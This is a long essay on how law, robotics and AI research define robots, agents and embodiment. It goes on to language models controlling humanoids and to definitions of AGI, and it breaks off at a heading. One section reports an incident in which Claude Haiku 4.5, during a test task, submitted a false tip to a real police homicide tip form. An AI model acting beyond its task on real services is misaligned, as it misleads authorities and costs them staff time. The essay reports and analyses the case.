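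Balkin also argues that a machine doesn't need a body to have social valence, the quality that makes people respond to it as if it were alive. In the film *Her*, a man falls in love with an operating system that has no body. Robots may seem alive because they move, but AI systems may seem alive because they speak, and people have linked speech with humanity far more than they have linked motion with it. Balkin prefers the term "substitution effect", which describes how people let a robot or an AI system stand in for a person or animal for some purposes and not for others. For example, a company may value a machine that works like an employee but can't join a union.

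This part of the reply weakens Calo's argument less than it seems to, because Calo claims only that robots provoke social responses more than other technology does, not that nothing else provokes them. Psychologists could test that claim. A film about a talking operating system shows that people find attachment to one believable, but it doesn't show whether voices or moving bodies have the stronger effect.

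### Other definitions, and the word in court

Law professor Neil Richards and roboticist William Smart proposed another definition of robots in a 2013 article: "non-biological autonomous agents". That could cover a trading program. Their fuller definition, which Herbert Burkert quotes in a review for the online law journal Jotwell, requires a constructed system that shows "both physical and mental agency" and is not biologically alive. The word "physical" probably excludes the trading program. A statute that used only the short definition would regulate far more than one that used the fuller definition.

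Richards and Smart are at least as worried about comparisons as about definitions. They warn against the "Android Fallacy", the idea that robots are just like people and that human-looking ones are different in kind from other robots. The more a robot resembles a person, the more tempted a judge may be to credit it with free will, and so to excuse its designers. If they are right, lawmakers should resist social valence, even though it does describe how people behave.

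Judges had been using the word "robot" for decades without an agreed meaning. In *Robots in American Law*, Calo (2016) studied court cases involving robots and concluded that judges generally hold poor and increasingly outdated views about them. Robohub's *American law needs a reboot when it comes to robots* reports that courts in several of the cases relied on dictionary definitions, which often contradicted one another.

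Calo describes some of the cases in Robohub's *What the past of robotics law says about its future* (2016). In 1958 a customs court had to classify an imported toy, a "mechanical walking robot". The duty was lower if the toy represented something animate. The court reasoned that a robot represents a human being, but the toy represented only a robot. In 1987 a Maryland court considered whether a tax on food sold where there is a performance applied to Chuck E. Cheese restaurants, which had singing animatronic puppets. It decided that the puppets did not perform. In the passage that Vice quotes, the court reasoned that a pre-programmed robot has no skill and leaves no room for "spontaneous human flaw".

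Judges also call people robots. Calo (2017), in *Robots as Legal Metaphors*, looks at cases where the word means that a person had no will of their own. This is a separate sense, but it shares an assumption with the cases about machines. According to the University of Miami School of Law's *Ryan Calo on 'Robots In American Law'*, judges commonly picture a robot as something that can act only as exactly directed. The definitions therefore varied more than this picture, which leaves out the emergent behavior that both Calo and Balkin thought would cause the most difficulty in deciding who is responsible.

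### Calo and Balkin without "robot" or "embodiment"

If the elimination test bars Calo and Balkin from using "robot", "embodiment" and "essential", much of their disagreement disappears. Both accept that programs without moving parts can cause serious harm, that software is often unpredictable, and that American courts compensate people more readily for broken legs than for lost files. They also agree that there is a continuum between machines that move and programs that don't.

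The disagreement over "essential qualities" is also partly about wording. Balkin takes the phrase to mean timeless properties that don't depend on how people use a thing. Calo, writing about the Internet, says he means the characteristics that distinguish it from earlier technology. He adds that the experiences a technology makes possible matter more for law than its precise architecture, which is close to Balkin's view. They still differ over method. Balkin thinks that lawyers should start from what people do with a technology, and that any list of its distinguishing features will soon need rewriting.

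At least one sentence passes the test: "Unpredictable machines that can physically injure people will be harder for the law to deal with than unpredictable programs that can't." Calo would accept it. He says systems that are both emergent and physical present "the most acute challenges", because the law is quicker to look for someone responsible when a person is physically hurt. Balkin would probably reject it, because he thinks some financial injuries matter just as much and expects the boundary between the two technologies to blur. They disagree partly about what courts and inventors will do, and partly about which injuries deserve the most attention.

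The disagreement matters in practice because Calo wants robotics law to become a distinct field, while Balkin treats robots and AI systems together. The FCC listing gives some support to both positions. Regulators wrote a separate rule for machines that move, as Calo might have expected, but they were partly worried about stolen data, which is also a risk with laptops.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

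Both positions can be applied to an incident from 2026. On July 18, Anthropic's language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was working on a test assignment to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips about open homicide cases. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the model filled in the site's tip form, indicating that it might have information about a murder listed there.

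The police did not learn of it until Anthropic told them on October 7, more than eleven weeks later. They then found the submission in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that the site had never forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists submitting a sensitive form on a real website among four kinds of unintended behavior, and describes the real-world impact of the cases as minimal. No detective seems to have followed up on the tip, but police staff had to search their records and officials met with Anthropic's representatives, according to *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026).

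The model had no actuator, so it was not a robot under the strict version of Calo's definition, and sending a tip is a clear case of providing information. The room that orders takeout makes this answer less certain. Both programs sent a message to strangers who might respond to it, and submitting the form added a false entry to a police database without anyone's help. A person who knowingly lies to the police can be prosecuted, so the law sometimes treats sending false information as an act. Calo could reply that an order creates a debt at once, while a tip has no effect until somebody believes it. The answer depends on how broadly he defines "act", not on further facts about the incident.

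If a humanoid robot had walked into a public library and typed the same tip on a keyboard, it would have been a robot by anybody's definition, and the police would have had the same false entry to deal with. Balkin's account better explains what went wrong in this case, because the minor harm came from a program that did something its makers had not intended while interacting with the world.

His main question, who should answer for such behavior, is unusually easy here because Anthropic had built the model and was running the test. In the statement Fortune quotes, the police make technology companies responsible for stopping their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. That duty would apply equally to a system with a body. Responsibility would be harder to assign if a customer had been running the model through another company's software, with instructions from several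 people, which is closer to the situation that worried Balkin.

Calo's point about physical injury is also sound. The city would probably struggle to get compensation for the hours its staff spent on the tip, because courts are reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses. But if a delivery robot had knocked down an officer on the way into the station, the officer would have a familiar kind of claim, even if it took years to work out whether the owner, the manufacturer or a programmer should pay.

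## Franklin, Graesser and Ziemke: what makes a program an agent and an agent embodied

The language model that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police had no body, but most people who work on AI would call it an agent. When the first software agents appeared in the mid-1990s, researchers struggled to say how they differed from other programs. Stan Franklin and Art Graesser, of the University of Memphis, wrote that when one of them mentioned working on autonomous agents, a colleague would often reply that agents sounded just like computer programs.

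### Definitions that admit every program, or none

Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, compared ten definitions of an agent. The broadest, from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, included anything one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser pointed out that what this definition includes depends on what counts as an environment. If the environment is whatever supplies a program's input and receives its output, every program is an agent, even one that adds two numbers and prints the answer. At the other extreme, Jose Brustoloni's definition required "autonomous, purposeful action in the real world", which excludes all software.

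The other definitions added their own requirements. Researchers at Apple required an agent to persist over time, Barbara Hayes-Roth of Stanford required it to reason, and IBM required it to work on behalf of a user or another program. Michael Coen of MIT defined software agents as programs that hold dialogues, negotiate and coordinate the transfer of information, a definition that had almost nothing in common with those before it on the list. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition came from the examples its author had in mind, and admitted that theirs did too.

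Franklin and Graesser traced definitions of "agent" to two ordinary senses of the word: someone who acts, and someone who acts in another's place with permission, as an estate agent does. Since the second person also has to act, they set out to define the first. By their definition, an autonomous agent is part of an environment, which it senses and acts on "over time" and in pursuit of "its own agenda". Its actions affect what it will sense later.

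The first part of the definition means that a system is an agent only in relation to some environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras is an agent in a lit room, but it stops being one when the lights go off because it can no longer sense anything, even though the robot itself has not changed. The system must also do its own sensing and acting, without anyone else feeding it input or interpreting its output. It can have "its own agenda" even if a programmer built that agenda in. "Over time" means that the system keeps running. The last part requires that what the system does now can change what it senses later.

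A payroll program reads the hours that people worked and prints their paychecks. It fails the definition because the paychecks don't normally affect what it reads next, and because it runs once and then "goes into a coma", as Franklin and Graesser put it, until someone calls it again. A thermostat meets the definition because it senses the temperature and switches the heating on and off all day to keep the room within a set range, which changes the temperature it senses next. Franklin and Graesser remarked that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes" and accepted the thermostat as an agent.

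The task a program performs doesn't settle whether it is an agent. A spell checker that someone runs on a finished document is typically not an agent, but one that corrects mistakes as a person types might be. The payroll program failed the test, but it would be harder to rule out if it woke itself on the last day of each month and read the yearly totals it had written the month before. Its output would then affect its later input, and whether it was an agent would depend on whether running once a month counts as acting "over time". A chatbot is also hard to classify, because its replies influence what the user types next but it does nothing between messages. The model that sent the tip is easier to classify as an agent, because it read web pages and acted on them to complete an assignment, and what it did on one page affected what it saw next.

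Franklin and Graesser expected this kind of trouble, writing that their definition "must fail around the edges" and that the class it defined was probably too large to be useful. They proposed adding further properties to name narrower classes, such as mobile agents or learning agents that communicate. This works much like Chalmers's subscripts. Two people who disagree about whether a thermostat is "really" an agent can agree that it is an agent in the minimal sense and that it doesn't learn.

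### Software with no physical body

The following year, Franklin (1997) responded to a journal's call for papers on whether an intelligent system needs a body. He argued in *Autonomous Agents as Embodied AI* that software without a body in the usual physical sense can be intelligent, but that it must still be embodied in a "situated" sense, as an autonomous agent structurally coupled to its surroundings. The biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela had introduced the term "structural coupling" for a relation in which a system and its environment can each change the other's state. Franklin used it more narrowly, to mean that an agent's design has to fit its environment, so that it senses the parts that matter to its needs and can act to meet them.

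One of Franklin's examples is Sumpy, a program that looks after the files on a computer running the Unix operating system. It senses by issuing the commands a person would type to list the files in a folder. It wanders from folder to folder, compresses some files, backs up others, and puts itself to sleep when the system is busy. Sumpy is embodied in Franklin's sense because it can sense and change the files in its environment, the file system. Balkin's remark that all computers have physical form has no bearing on this case, because Sumpy's embodiment does not depend on the machine's casing.

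"Embodied" in this sense adds very little to "autonomous agent". Franklin explains structural coupling as part of what an agent needs in order to affect what it senses later, and the definition of an agent already required it to do that. His view that intelligence must be embodied therefore doesn't mean that it needs a robot.

Researchers in robotics and in software needed a common definition if they were to compare their systems, and in 1999 Quick, Dautenhahn and colleagues, in *On Bots and Bacteria*, proposed one that mentions neither matter nor agents. A system X is embodied in an environment E if, whenever both exist, some of E's possible states can perturb the state of X and some of X's possible states can perturb the state of E. Writing A for the set of X's possible states and B for the set of E's possible states, the condition is:

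∀t at which X and E both exist: (∃b ∈ B such that b can perturb X) and (∃a ∈ A such that a can perturb E)

The influence must be possible in both directions, though it need not be constant. A character in a recorded film can make an audience cry, but the audience cannot change the film, so the character is not embodied in the cinema. A video game character is embodied among the players if it and they react to each other.

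Quick and colleagues were building a program called Phenomorph to try out the idea. It moved through web pages roughly as the bacterium *E. coli* moves through water. The bacterium swims smoothly when it meets nutrients and otherwise tends to tumble in random directions. Phenomorph followed links in one of two corresponding ways, depending on how many of the user's keywords it found on a page. At the time of the paper, it could not yet find information reliably. It also fits the definition slightly awkwardly, because the pages clearly changed Phenomorph's state but Phenomorph perturbed the web only in minor ways. Following a link leaves the page as it was, though it may add an entry to a server's log.

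### The granite outcrop and Riegler's objection

According to the cognitive scientist Tom Ziemke's *Are Robots Embodied?*, an early version of a paper discussed below, Quick and Dautenhahn themselves gave a stranger example. Let X be an outcrop of granite and E the Antarctic tundra around it. The wind continually acts on the rock, so some states of E can perturb X. The rock diverts the wind, so some states of X can perturb E. Both conditions hold for as long as the rock and the tundra exist, so the outcrop counts as embodied in the tundra.

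A rock would fail Franklin's version of structural coupling, since it has no needs and doesn't sense anything. Quick and colleagues meant their definition to be this broad. They wrote that being embodied doesn't guarantee any interesting interaction, and that the useful question is how embodied a system is. They suggested measuring this by the complexity of everything that could pass between the system and its environment, which would presumably put a bacterium far above a rock. But they offered the measure only as a possibility, and like ISO's "degree of autonomy", it sets no minimum.

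Riegler (2002), in *When is a cognitive system embodied?*, objected that every system is structurally coupled to its environment in one sense or another. Keystrokes perturb a word processor, for example. If structural coupling is enough for embodiment, the claim that intelligence needs embodiment excludes nothing. Riegler kept structural coupling as a requirement and added that the system must have "gained competence" in the environment where it developed.

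The granite outcrop fails this standard because it isn't competent at anything. Most robots fail it too. Riegler argued that a robot whose designer has specified its parts and goals in advance is merely embedded in its surroundings, however well it moves around them. A program could in principle be embodied if it developed its abilities in its own environment. Riegler thought that most or all AI programs of the time fell short because people had designed them, not because they lacked a physical body.

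Embodiment is also relative to a domain. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof but was reacting to cues from the people watching. In Riegler's terms, Hans was embodied in the physical world, where horses have developed, but not in the world of arithmetic.

Riegler's definition is harder to apply to AI that learns. A language model acquires its abilities in training rather than from engineers writing them out line by line, so someone could argue that it is embodied in the world of text. Riegler might answer that the company chose the training goal, since he held that a designed system's main driving force is always its designer's goal. The definition also doesn't settle whether a robot that learns to walk in a simulator and then works in a warehouse is embodied in the warehouse, because the robot developed in one environment and uses its competence in another.

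Franklin and Riegler also seem to disagree about thermostats. Franklin says a thermostat has a drive to keep the temperature within a range, while Riegler holds that the purposes of machines built so far exist only in an observer's description. This part of their disagreement is probably verbal. If they avoided the words "drive", "goal" and "purpose", both would say that people built a device that switches the heating at certain temperatures, and Franklin even describes such a drive as a straightforward causal mechanism. They differ in substance about whether engineers could ever design a system as capable as an animal, which Riegler thought practically impossible and Franklin took as a research goal.

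### Ziemke's six notions of embodiment

By then many people were using "embodiment" in different ways, so Ziemke (2003), in *What's that Thing Called Embodiment?*, sorted the uses into six groups by the kind of body each requires.

Structural coupling, in the sense of Quick and colleagues, is the broadest. It admits software, animals, robots and the granite outcrop.

Historical embodiment requires a system's present form to result from a history of interaction with its environment. Ziemke puts Riegler's definition in this category. Historical embodiment covers many living things, perhaps all, and leaves out most machines people have designed. It doesn't require a physical body. The outcrop is a borderline case under the looser versions of this notion, because centuries of wind have presumably shaped it, although it has not gained any competence.

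Physical embodiment requires a material body. This excludes software agents such as Sumpy but again includes the outcrop, along with chairs and tables. Some researchers therefore require more than a body. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, for example, argued that an intelligent system must be connected to the physical world through sensors and actuators. Ziemke considered listing this as a separate "sensorimotor" notion but decided against it, because sensors and motors are difficult to distinguish from any other channel through which a system and its surroundings affect each other.

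Organismoid embodiment requires a body that resembles a living one in its form or in its ways of sensing and moving. The resemblance can be slight. Lund, Webb and Hallam built a wheeled robot to model how crickets move toward the sound of other crickets. They placed its two microphones as far apart as a cricket's ears, but the robot otherwise looked nothing like an insect. The spacing of the microphones reduced the processing the robot needed to respond to the right sound frequencies.

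Humanoid robots also belong here. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that a neural network without a front and back or an up and down would be at a serious disadvantage in learning to cope with the human world. On a related view, people understand "grasping an idea" through their experience of grasping objects, so a robot without a hand could hardly understand the phrase. Ziemke notes that even if arms and legs are essential to human thought, this notion doesn't explain why.

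Organismic embodiment is limited to living things. According to Maturana and Varela, an organism continually produces its own components, a property they called autopoiesis, whereas other processes make the parts of a car or a robot. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had earlier drawn a similar contrast between a watch, whose parts must be made before it is assembled, and a newt, which grows its own parts from a single cell. Organismic embodiment excludes every existing robot, though Ziemke allows that an artificial system might one day maintain itself as organisms do. The notion still includes every bacterium, so it doesn't explain what is special about human thinking.

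Social embodiment concerns the part that posture, gestures and facial expressions play when people deal with one another. For example, people tend to mimic the posture of someone they are watching. Ziemke's earlier paper listed five notions of embodiment, and he added this one later. He left open whether social embodiment needs a living body or could also exist in robots and programs.

Only some of the notions can be ranked from loose to strict. Structural coupling includes the next four. Physical embodiment includes organismoid embodiment, which in turn includes organismic embodiment, because Ziemke counts the bodies of organisms as organism-like. Historical and physical embodiment overlap, but neither includes the other. A chair is physically but not historically embodied, a program that organized itself would be historically but not physically embodied, and a cricket is both. Social embodiment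 cuts across the rest because it concerns what a body does in the company of others, not what it is made of. The table applies the first five notions, and the sensorimotor version of the third, to particular cases.

| Notion | Granite outcrop | Sumpy | Self-organized program | Cricket-like robot | Cricket |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural coupling | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Historical | Borderline | No | Yes | No | Yes |
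| Physical | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Physical, with sensors and motors | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Organismoid | No | No | No | Yes, in one respect | Yes |
| Organismic | No | No | No | No | Yes |

People who say that general intelligence requires a body could be using any of the definitions in this table. Almost any program that can run meets the first definition, but no existing robot meets the last.

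### "Embodied AI" in current use

In engineering, "embodied AI" usually refers to the sensorimotor version of physical embodiment. In *China's Embodied AI*, a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Hannas, Chang and colleagues (2025) follow the Chinese researchers Lu Cewu and Wang He in defining it as an intelligent system that "perceives and acts based on the physical body" and adapts by interacting with its environment. *Towards general embodied intelligence*, a survey from August 2026, also requires a physical body capable of sensing and motor control.

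But Hannas and colleagues also report that Chinese usage covers virtual as well as physical forms. They cite a three-year plan for embodied AI from Beijing's Haidian district, which defines embodiment as the ability to interact with environments in real time through perception and interaction, and they read "environments" as including virtual ones. This definition is close to Franklin's, and Sumpy would arguably qualify. Whether the term includes virtual forms matters for measuring China's progress. Hannas and colleagues write that Haidian alone has 297 embodied intelligence companies, and it would be useful to know how many of them work with machines that move.

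*Embodied AI*, a policy paper by Perlo, Robey and colleagues (2025), uses the term for systems that are grounded in the physical world and learn through perception and action. This is physical embodiment with an element of historical embodiment, since the system has to learn. They place embodied AI where agentic AI and classical robots overlap. This excludes a traditional welding arm, because it lacks autonomy, and a chatbot, because it lacks a body. They also call the term "partly a marketing technique" for setting recent products apart from traditional robotics. They have a point, because a welding arm has as much of a body as the newest humanoid. The AI is new, but the word "embodied" distinguishes these machines from chatbots, not from older robots.

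*Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (November 2026) rejects as "reductionist" the view that the field of embodied intelligence consists of installing large models on robots. It requires a closed loop of perception, thought and action in the physical world, and the system must acquire its knowledge and skills by exploring and handling things instead of passively taking in data. This combines physical and historical embodiment more fully than Perlo and colleagues do. A robot arm that runs on a model trained entirely on text and recorded video would meet Lu and Wang's definition if it adapts to its surroundings, but it would have trouble meeting this one.

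Other researchers accept simulated bodies. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) defines an embodied system as an autonomous physical, biological or simulated system that receives input through sensors, acts through actuators and keeps its identity over time. Such a system generally has a body whose shape limits what it can do. *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025) also counts agents in virtual spaces, and Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, treat agents in physics simulations as virtually embodied. None of Ziemke's notions fits these agents well. Physical embodiment excludes them, and structural coupling puts a simulated dog with four legs and a sense of balance in the same group as Sumpy, which has no shape.

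*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) goes further and includes agents with a "visual, virtual, or physical form". An animated face that talks to customers counts as embodied, but an agent that exists only on the web and has no visual form does not. Giving a cartoon face to the model that sent the false tip would therefore have made it embodied. A face need not change how a system senses or acts, so the distinction makes little sense if embodiment is about those abilities. It fits better with one of the paper's stated purposes for embodiment, increasing users' trust. The closest of Ziemke's notions is social embodiment, applied here to pictures of living bodies instead of the bodies themselves.

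Some writers have turned to the term "physical AI". In *Physical AI*, an October 2026 monograph, the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory acknowledges that researchers don't agree on what the term means and proposes to reserve it for systems that "perceive, model, and act upon the physical world through continuous feedback", which is again the sensorimotor version of physical embodiment. The team distinguishes physical AI from embodied AI, whereas Hannas and colleagues treat the two terms as synonyms, so changing the term has not removed the ambiguity.

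The choice of definition would matter most if a government acted on the advice of Perlo and colleagues, who want mandatory testing and certification for embodied AI, partly because such systems can hit and cut people. A law that used the definition in *Embodied AI Agents* would require those tests for the animated face on a bank's website. The definition in *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* might exempt a robot arm that learned only from recorded video, even though it could injure a worker as badly as one that learned by practice.

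## A language model driving a humanoid: one system under several definitions

A single language model can now write software, fill in web forms and operate a humanoid robot, all with the same weights (the numbers that training produces). Whether the model counts as a robot, an agent or an embodied system therefore depends on what it is connected to. Two experiments from November 2026 illustrate this.

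### Ten tasks for a simulated humanoid

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which the benchmarking firm gave general-purpose language models control of a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a head camera. The models worked inside a coding agent harness, software that lets a language model write programs, run them and read the results. Each model received a simple objective, such as putting a dish into a dishwasher rack. It saw the scene through the camera and moved the robot with code.

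The model had five practice episodes for each task. The firm then kept only the files the model had written (notes, code and reusable skills) and ran ten scored episodes, each in a new room with different lighting and task details. Every scored episode started from a fresh copy of those files, so the model could not improve from one to the next.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41. With partial credit for unfinished attempts, they scored 71.0, 57.5 and 53.7 out of 100. Astra succeeded every time at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus, and fitting a part onto a cart that a conveyor brought. But in 90 episodes, all the models together left only five dishes in the rack, and none got any laundry into the washing machine. Astra's 61% success rate averages tasks it had mastered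 and tasks it could hardly do, so it is a poor guide to how well the model would do a new chore.

A humanoid also needs software that turns a decision such as "go to the table" into coordinated joint movements. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common arrangement with three layers. The top layer, a model that processes images and language, selects what to do. The middle layer, a model trained for robots, turns that decision into commands, and the bottom layer, a controller, carries out the movement. The team removed the middle layer and had OpenAI's Astra choose from a library of skills for navigating, picking things up and opening drawers. Using these skills, a real G1 tidied a kitchen it had not been in before.

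Artificial Analysis describes its models as "directly controlling" the humanoid, so they too probably had no intermediate model trained on robot data. They probably did use a low-level controller, though. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and if the models had been learning to balance 29 joints from five practice episodes, the robot would surely have fallen at least once. Earlier models tested by Anthropic mostly failed when they had to drive the joints themselves, but completed real navigation and handling tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. Astra's score therefore partly reflects how well the low-level controller works.

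Language models were much worse at this a year earlier. In Butter-Bench, a 2025 test by the company Andon Labs, they steered a wheeled robot through the steps of fetching and delivering butter. The best model scored 40%, while people steering the same robot averaged 95%. *Evaluation of Habitat Robotics using Large Language Models* (2025) concluded from results at the time that such models "lack an embodied understanding of the physical world".

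### Gemini Robotics 2.5 on a production line

In the same month, Google DeepMind announced a model made for robots. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) called it the company's most capable vision-language-action model, meaning one that turns camera images and an instruction into motor commands. In a proof of concept on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, the model controlled the arms and hands of Apollo 2, a humanoid made by Apptronik. The robot took metal brackets out of bulk bins in the order the line needed them and placed them in the matching containers. A second model, Gemini Robotics ER, tracked the workflow.

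The pair succeeded 96% of the time, but Google did not disclose how many attempts this covers, how long the task took or how fast the line ran (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). The figure also isn't typical of the model. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), Google's own evaluation covered more than 200 tasks. Success at closing a toolbox lid rose from 0% with the earlier model to 93%, but success at sweeping rubbish into a dustpan rose from 0% to only 52%.

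Google makes its robot models by further training a general model. The first Gemini Robotics was built on Gemini 2.0, with physical movement added as a new kind of output, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*. Parada (2025) wrote in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* that Google fine-tuned the later version's planning model and acting model on different datasets.

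Collecting data for this kind of training takes a lot of human work. A robotics expert interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* says that a person teleoperates a robot through a task hundreds of times, and then developers train a model on the demonstrations. Abdullahi (2026) reports in *Apptronik Debuts New Apollo 2 Humanoid, Launches 90,000-Square-Foot ‘Robot Park’* that Apptronik has opened a 90,000-square-foot site in Austin to gather data for training humanoids with Google DeepMind.

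Practice in the Artificial Analysis test left each model with new files but unchanged weights, whereas training on robot data changes the weights. The success rates of 61% and 96% don't show which approach is better, because the first covers ten varied tasks in unfamiliar rooms and the second covers a single factory job that the developers had prepared for.

### The same model in four arrangements

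The table applies five of the earlier definitions to a language model in four arrangements. The first two columns concern whether it is a robot, the third whether it is an autonomous agent, and the last two whether it is embodied. The "bare model" is the weights with just enough software to produce one reply to one input. The coding agent is the same model working on someone's files, without a robot.

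| System | Robot (ISO) | Robot (Calo) | Agent (Franklin and Graesser) | Embodied (Quick and colleagues) | Physically embodied (Ziemke) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare model | No | No | Probably not | Yes, while running | No |
| Model with a simulated body | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |
| Model with a real body | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Coding agent | No | Probably not | Yes | Yes | No |

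The bare model probably isn't an agent, because like the payroll program it runs when called and then stops. This is uncertain because its replies affect its later input in a long conversation. It meets the looser test of Quick and colleagues because it and its user can influence each other.

Calo's definition is the hardest to apply. The simulated G1 has no physical fingers and changes only the simulation. Calo's projected figure had no physical fingers either, but its takeout orders changed something outside its room. In this respect the coding agent is closer to being a robot than the simulated G1, even though it has no limbs, because it might delete a company's records or place an order.

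The last column doesn't count the physical chips that every model runs on. If it did, every entry in the column would be "yes", and the notion would no longer exclude software agents.

ISO's autonomy clause doesn't exclude the real humanoid, even if the language model steering it runs outside the machine. The clause rules out only *human* intervention, and here, unlike with a teleoperated arm, no human intervenes.

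The simulated humanoid and the coding agent get the same answer in every column, which makes sense because the model in the Artificial Analysis test was a coding agent whose programs moved a simulated robot. Engineers who count simulated bodies as embodied AI would group the simulated humanoid with the real one instead. Both groupings fit the facts, and which is more useful depends largely on whether a model that can do a job in a simulator can also do it on hardware.

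A verbal dispute could start when two people have different rows of the table in mind. One says that GPT-6.2 Astra is a robot, thinking of it controlling a pair of arms, and the other says that it is only software, thinking of the weights. Both may still accept every entry in the table.

### Weights in a data center, a body in a factory

Even the third row leaves open what "the system" is. If the model runs in a data center in Virginia and controls a humanoid in a factory in Hungary over a network, the system could be the humanoid, the computers, or both.

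The humanoid by itself senses and moves but does little of the processing, though it may keep its own balance. In Calo's terms, it is therefore close to a remote-control car. ISO treats control software as part of the robot, so under its definition a single robot is in two countries. An engineer can work with this definition, but an inspector at the Hungarian border would see only the body, not the software that the rules count as part of the machine.

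If the network fails, the combined system stops being an agent in the factory, just as Franklin and Graesser's camera-equipped robot did when the lights went off.

It is also difficult to count a model's bodies. A company can run many copies of the same weights at once, with one driving a humanoid while others answer questions or write code. If "the model" means the weights, it may have hundreds of bodies. If it means one running copy with its own notes and camera feed, then a copy driving a humanoid has one body for as long as its session lasts, and most copies have none. We can't say whether GPT-6.2 Astra has a body until we choose between these meanings. The choice matters when someone wants to shut the system down, because switching off the humanoid leaves the model running elsewhere.

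A third definition leaves the body out of the system. Phillip Isola, in *Robot-Use Agents*, suggests that any physical robot, or any device connected to the internet, may soon be available to AI agents, just as digital tools already are. On this view, the agent uses a humanoid for a while, as a builder uses a rented excavator. Someone who calls the humanoid part of the agent would probably make the same predictions about what happens when the cable is cut or the software has a fault, in which case the two views differ only in wording.

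### Questions that no definition settles

Artificial Analysis ran every episode in a simulator, so its results can't show whether the skills carry over to hardware. The Mercedes-Benz trial did use real robots. 宋 reports that Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said performance improved markedly after a few weeks of further training and dropped only slightly on the real production line. That is encouraging for moving a robot into a factory, but Cardenas gave no figures, and he was describing a model that developers had trained for the job.

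A test by the robotics company XDOF bears more directly on general-purpose models. 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026) reports that XDOF had GPT-6.2 Astra control a real two-armed robot on 16 tasks, with 30 attempts at each. It succeeded 41.2% of the time, up from 19.6% for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also tied a knot in a rope and spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done before in that test. Language models can clearly handle real objects to some extent. But the tasks and robots differed, so the gap between 61% in simulation and 41% here doesn't measure how much performance drops on real hardware. Measuring that would require running the same ten tasks on a real G1.

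People also disagree about how much data from robot bodies a model needs. Five practice episodes per task is very little compared with hundreds of demonstrations, and Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) ranks general-purpose language models first and second in its index of robot control, ahead of every model with an architecture designed for robots. This is fairly strong evidence against the view that a model must learn mainly from robot data to control a robot well, but weaker evidence that robot data is unnecessary. The count of five episodes leaves out any recordings of robots in the models' original training, as well as the work that went into the lower-level controllers. The Mercedes-Benz result suggests that training for a particular job may still be worthwhile when a factory needs high reliability, but no general-purpose model attempted the same job, so we can't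 tell how much the extra training added.

Delay may be the most serious practical obstacle to controlling a robot with a large model in a distant data center. Isola notes that language model agents are slow to issue each command because they spend time thinking and internet speeds are limited. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on a real two-armed robot. The model succeeded in 90% of attempts at a harder object-selection task, compared with 30% for conventional control software, but the setup needed adjustments for the delay, and each episode cost about $5.

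The two November tests provide little evidence about this. A simulator can pause while a model computes its next action, so a good simulated score is informative about delay only if the simulation keeps running. A production line does keep running, but Google has not said how fast this one moved, and a robot that places 96% of its brackets correctly is still of little use if the cars have to wait for it.

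## Definitions of AGI, and whether they include physical work

Language models can do much office work, but those that controlled a simulated humanoid in November 2026 could hardly load a dishwasher. Whether that failure counts against calling a model AGI depends on which tasks a definition includes, how well it requires a system to do them, and whether it requires physical action.

Whether AGI includes physical work has been unclear since the term first appeared. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) traces the term to a 1997 article on military technology by Mark Gubrud. His definition required systems to be usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. Those operations involve a lot of physical work, but a system that replaced the human intelligence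 in them might take over only the planning. Shane Legg coined the same term in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's article, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). Legg's definition, a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, leaves out physical work.

### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, a co-founder of Apple, suggested in 2010 that a machine should be able to enter an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. It would have to find the kitchen, the coffee and a mug, and work out how to use a coffee maker it had never seen. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus later proposed five tasks for judging AGI. One is a harder version of Wozniak's, working as a competent cook in any kitchen. The other four, which include understanding a novel and writing a 10,000-line program without bugs, don't need a body.

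The coffee test is both too broad and too narrow as a definition of AGI. A company could train a robot in thousands of kitchens until it could make coffee anywhere, and the robot might be able to do nothing else. A program that proved theorems and ran a company's accounts would fail because it had no hands. A paralyzed person would also fail, though nobody doubts that person's general intelligence. The test is more useful for checking whether a robot can cope with unfamiliar places.

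### "Most economically valuable work"

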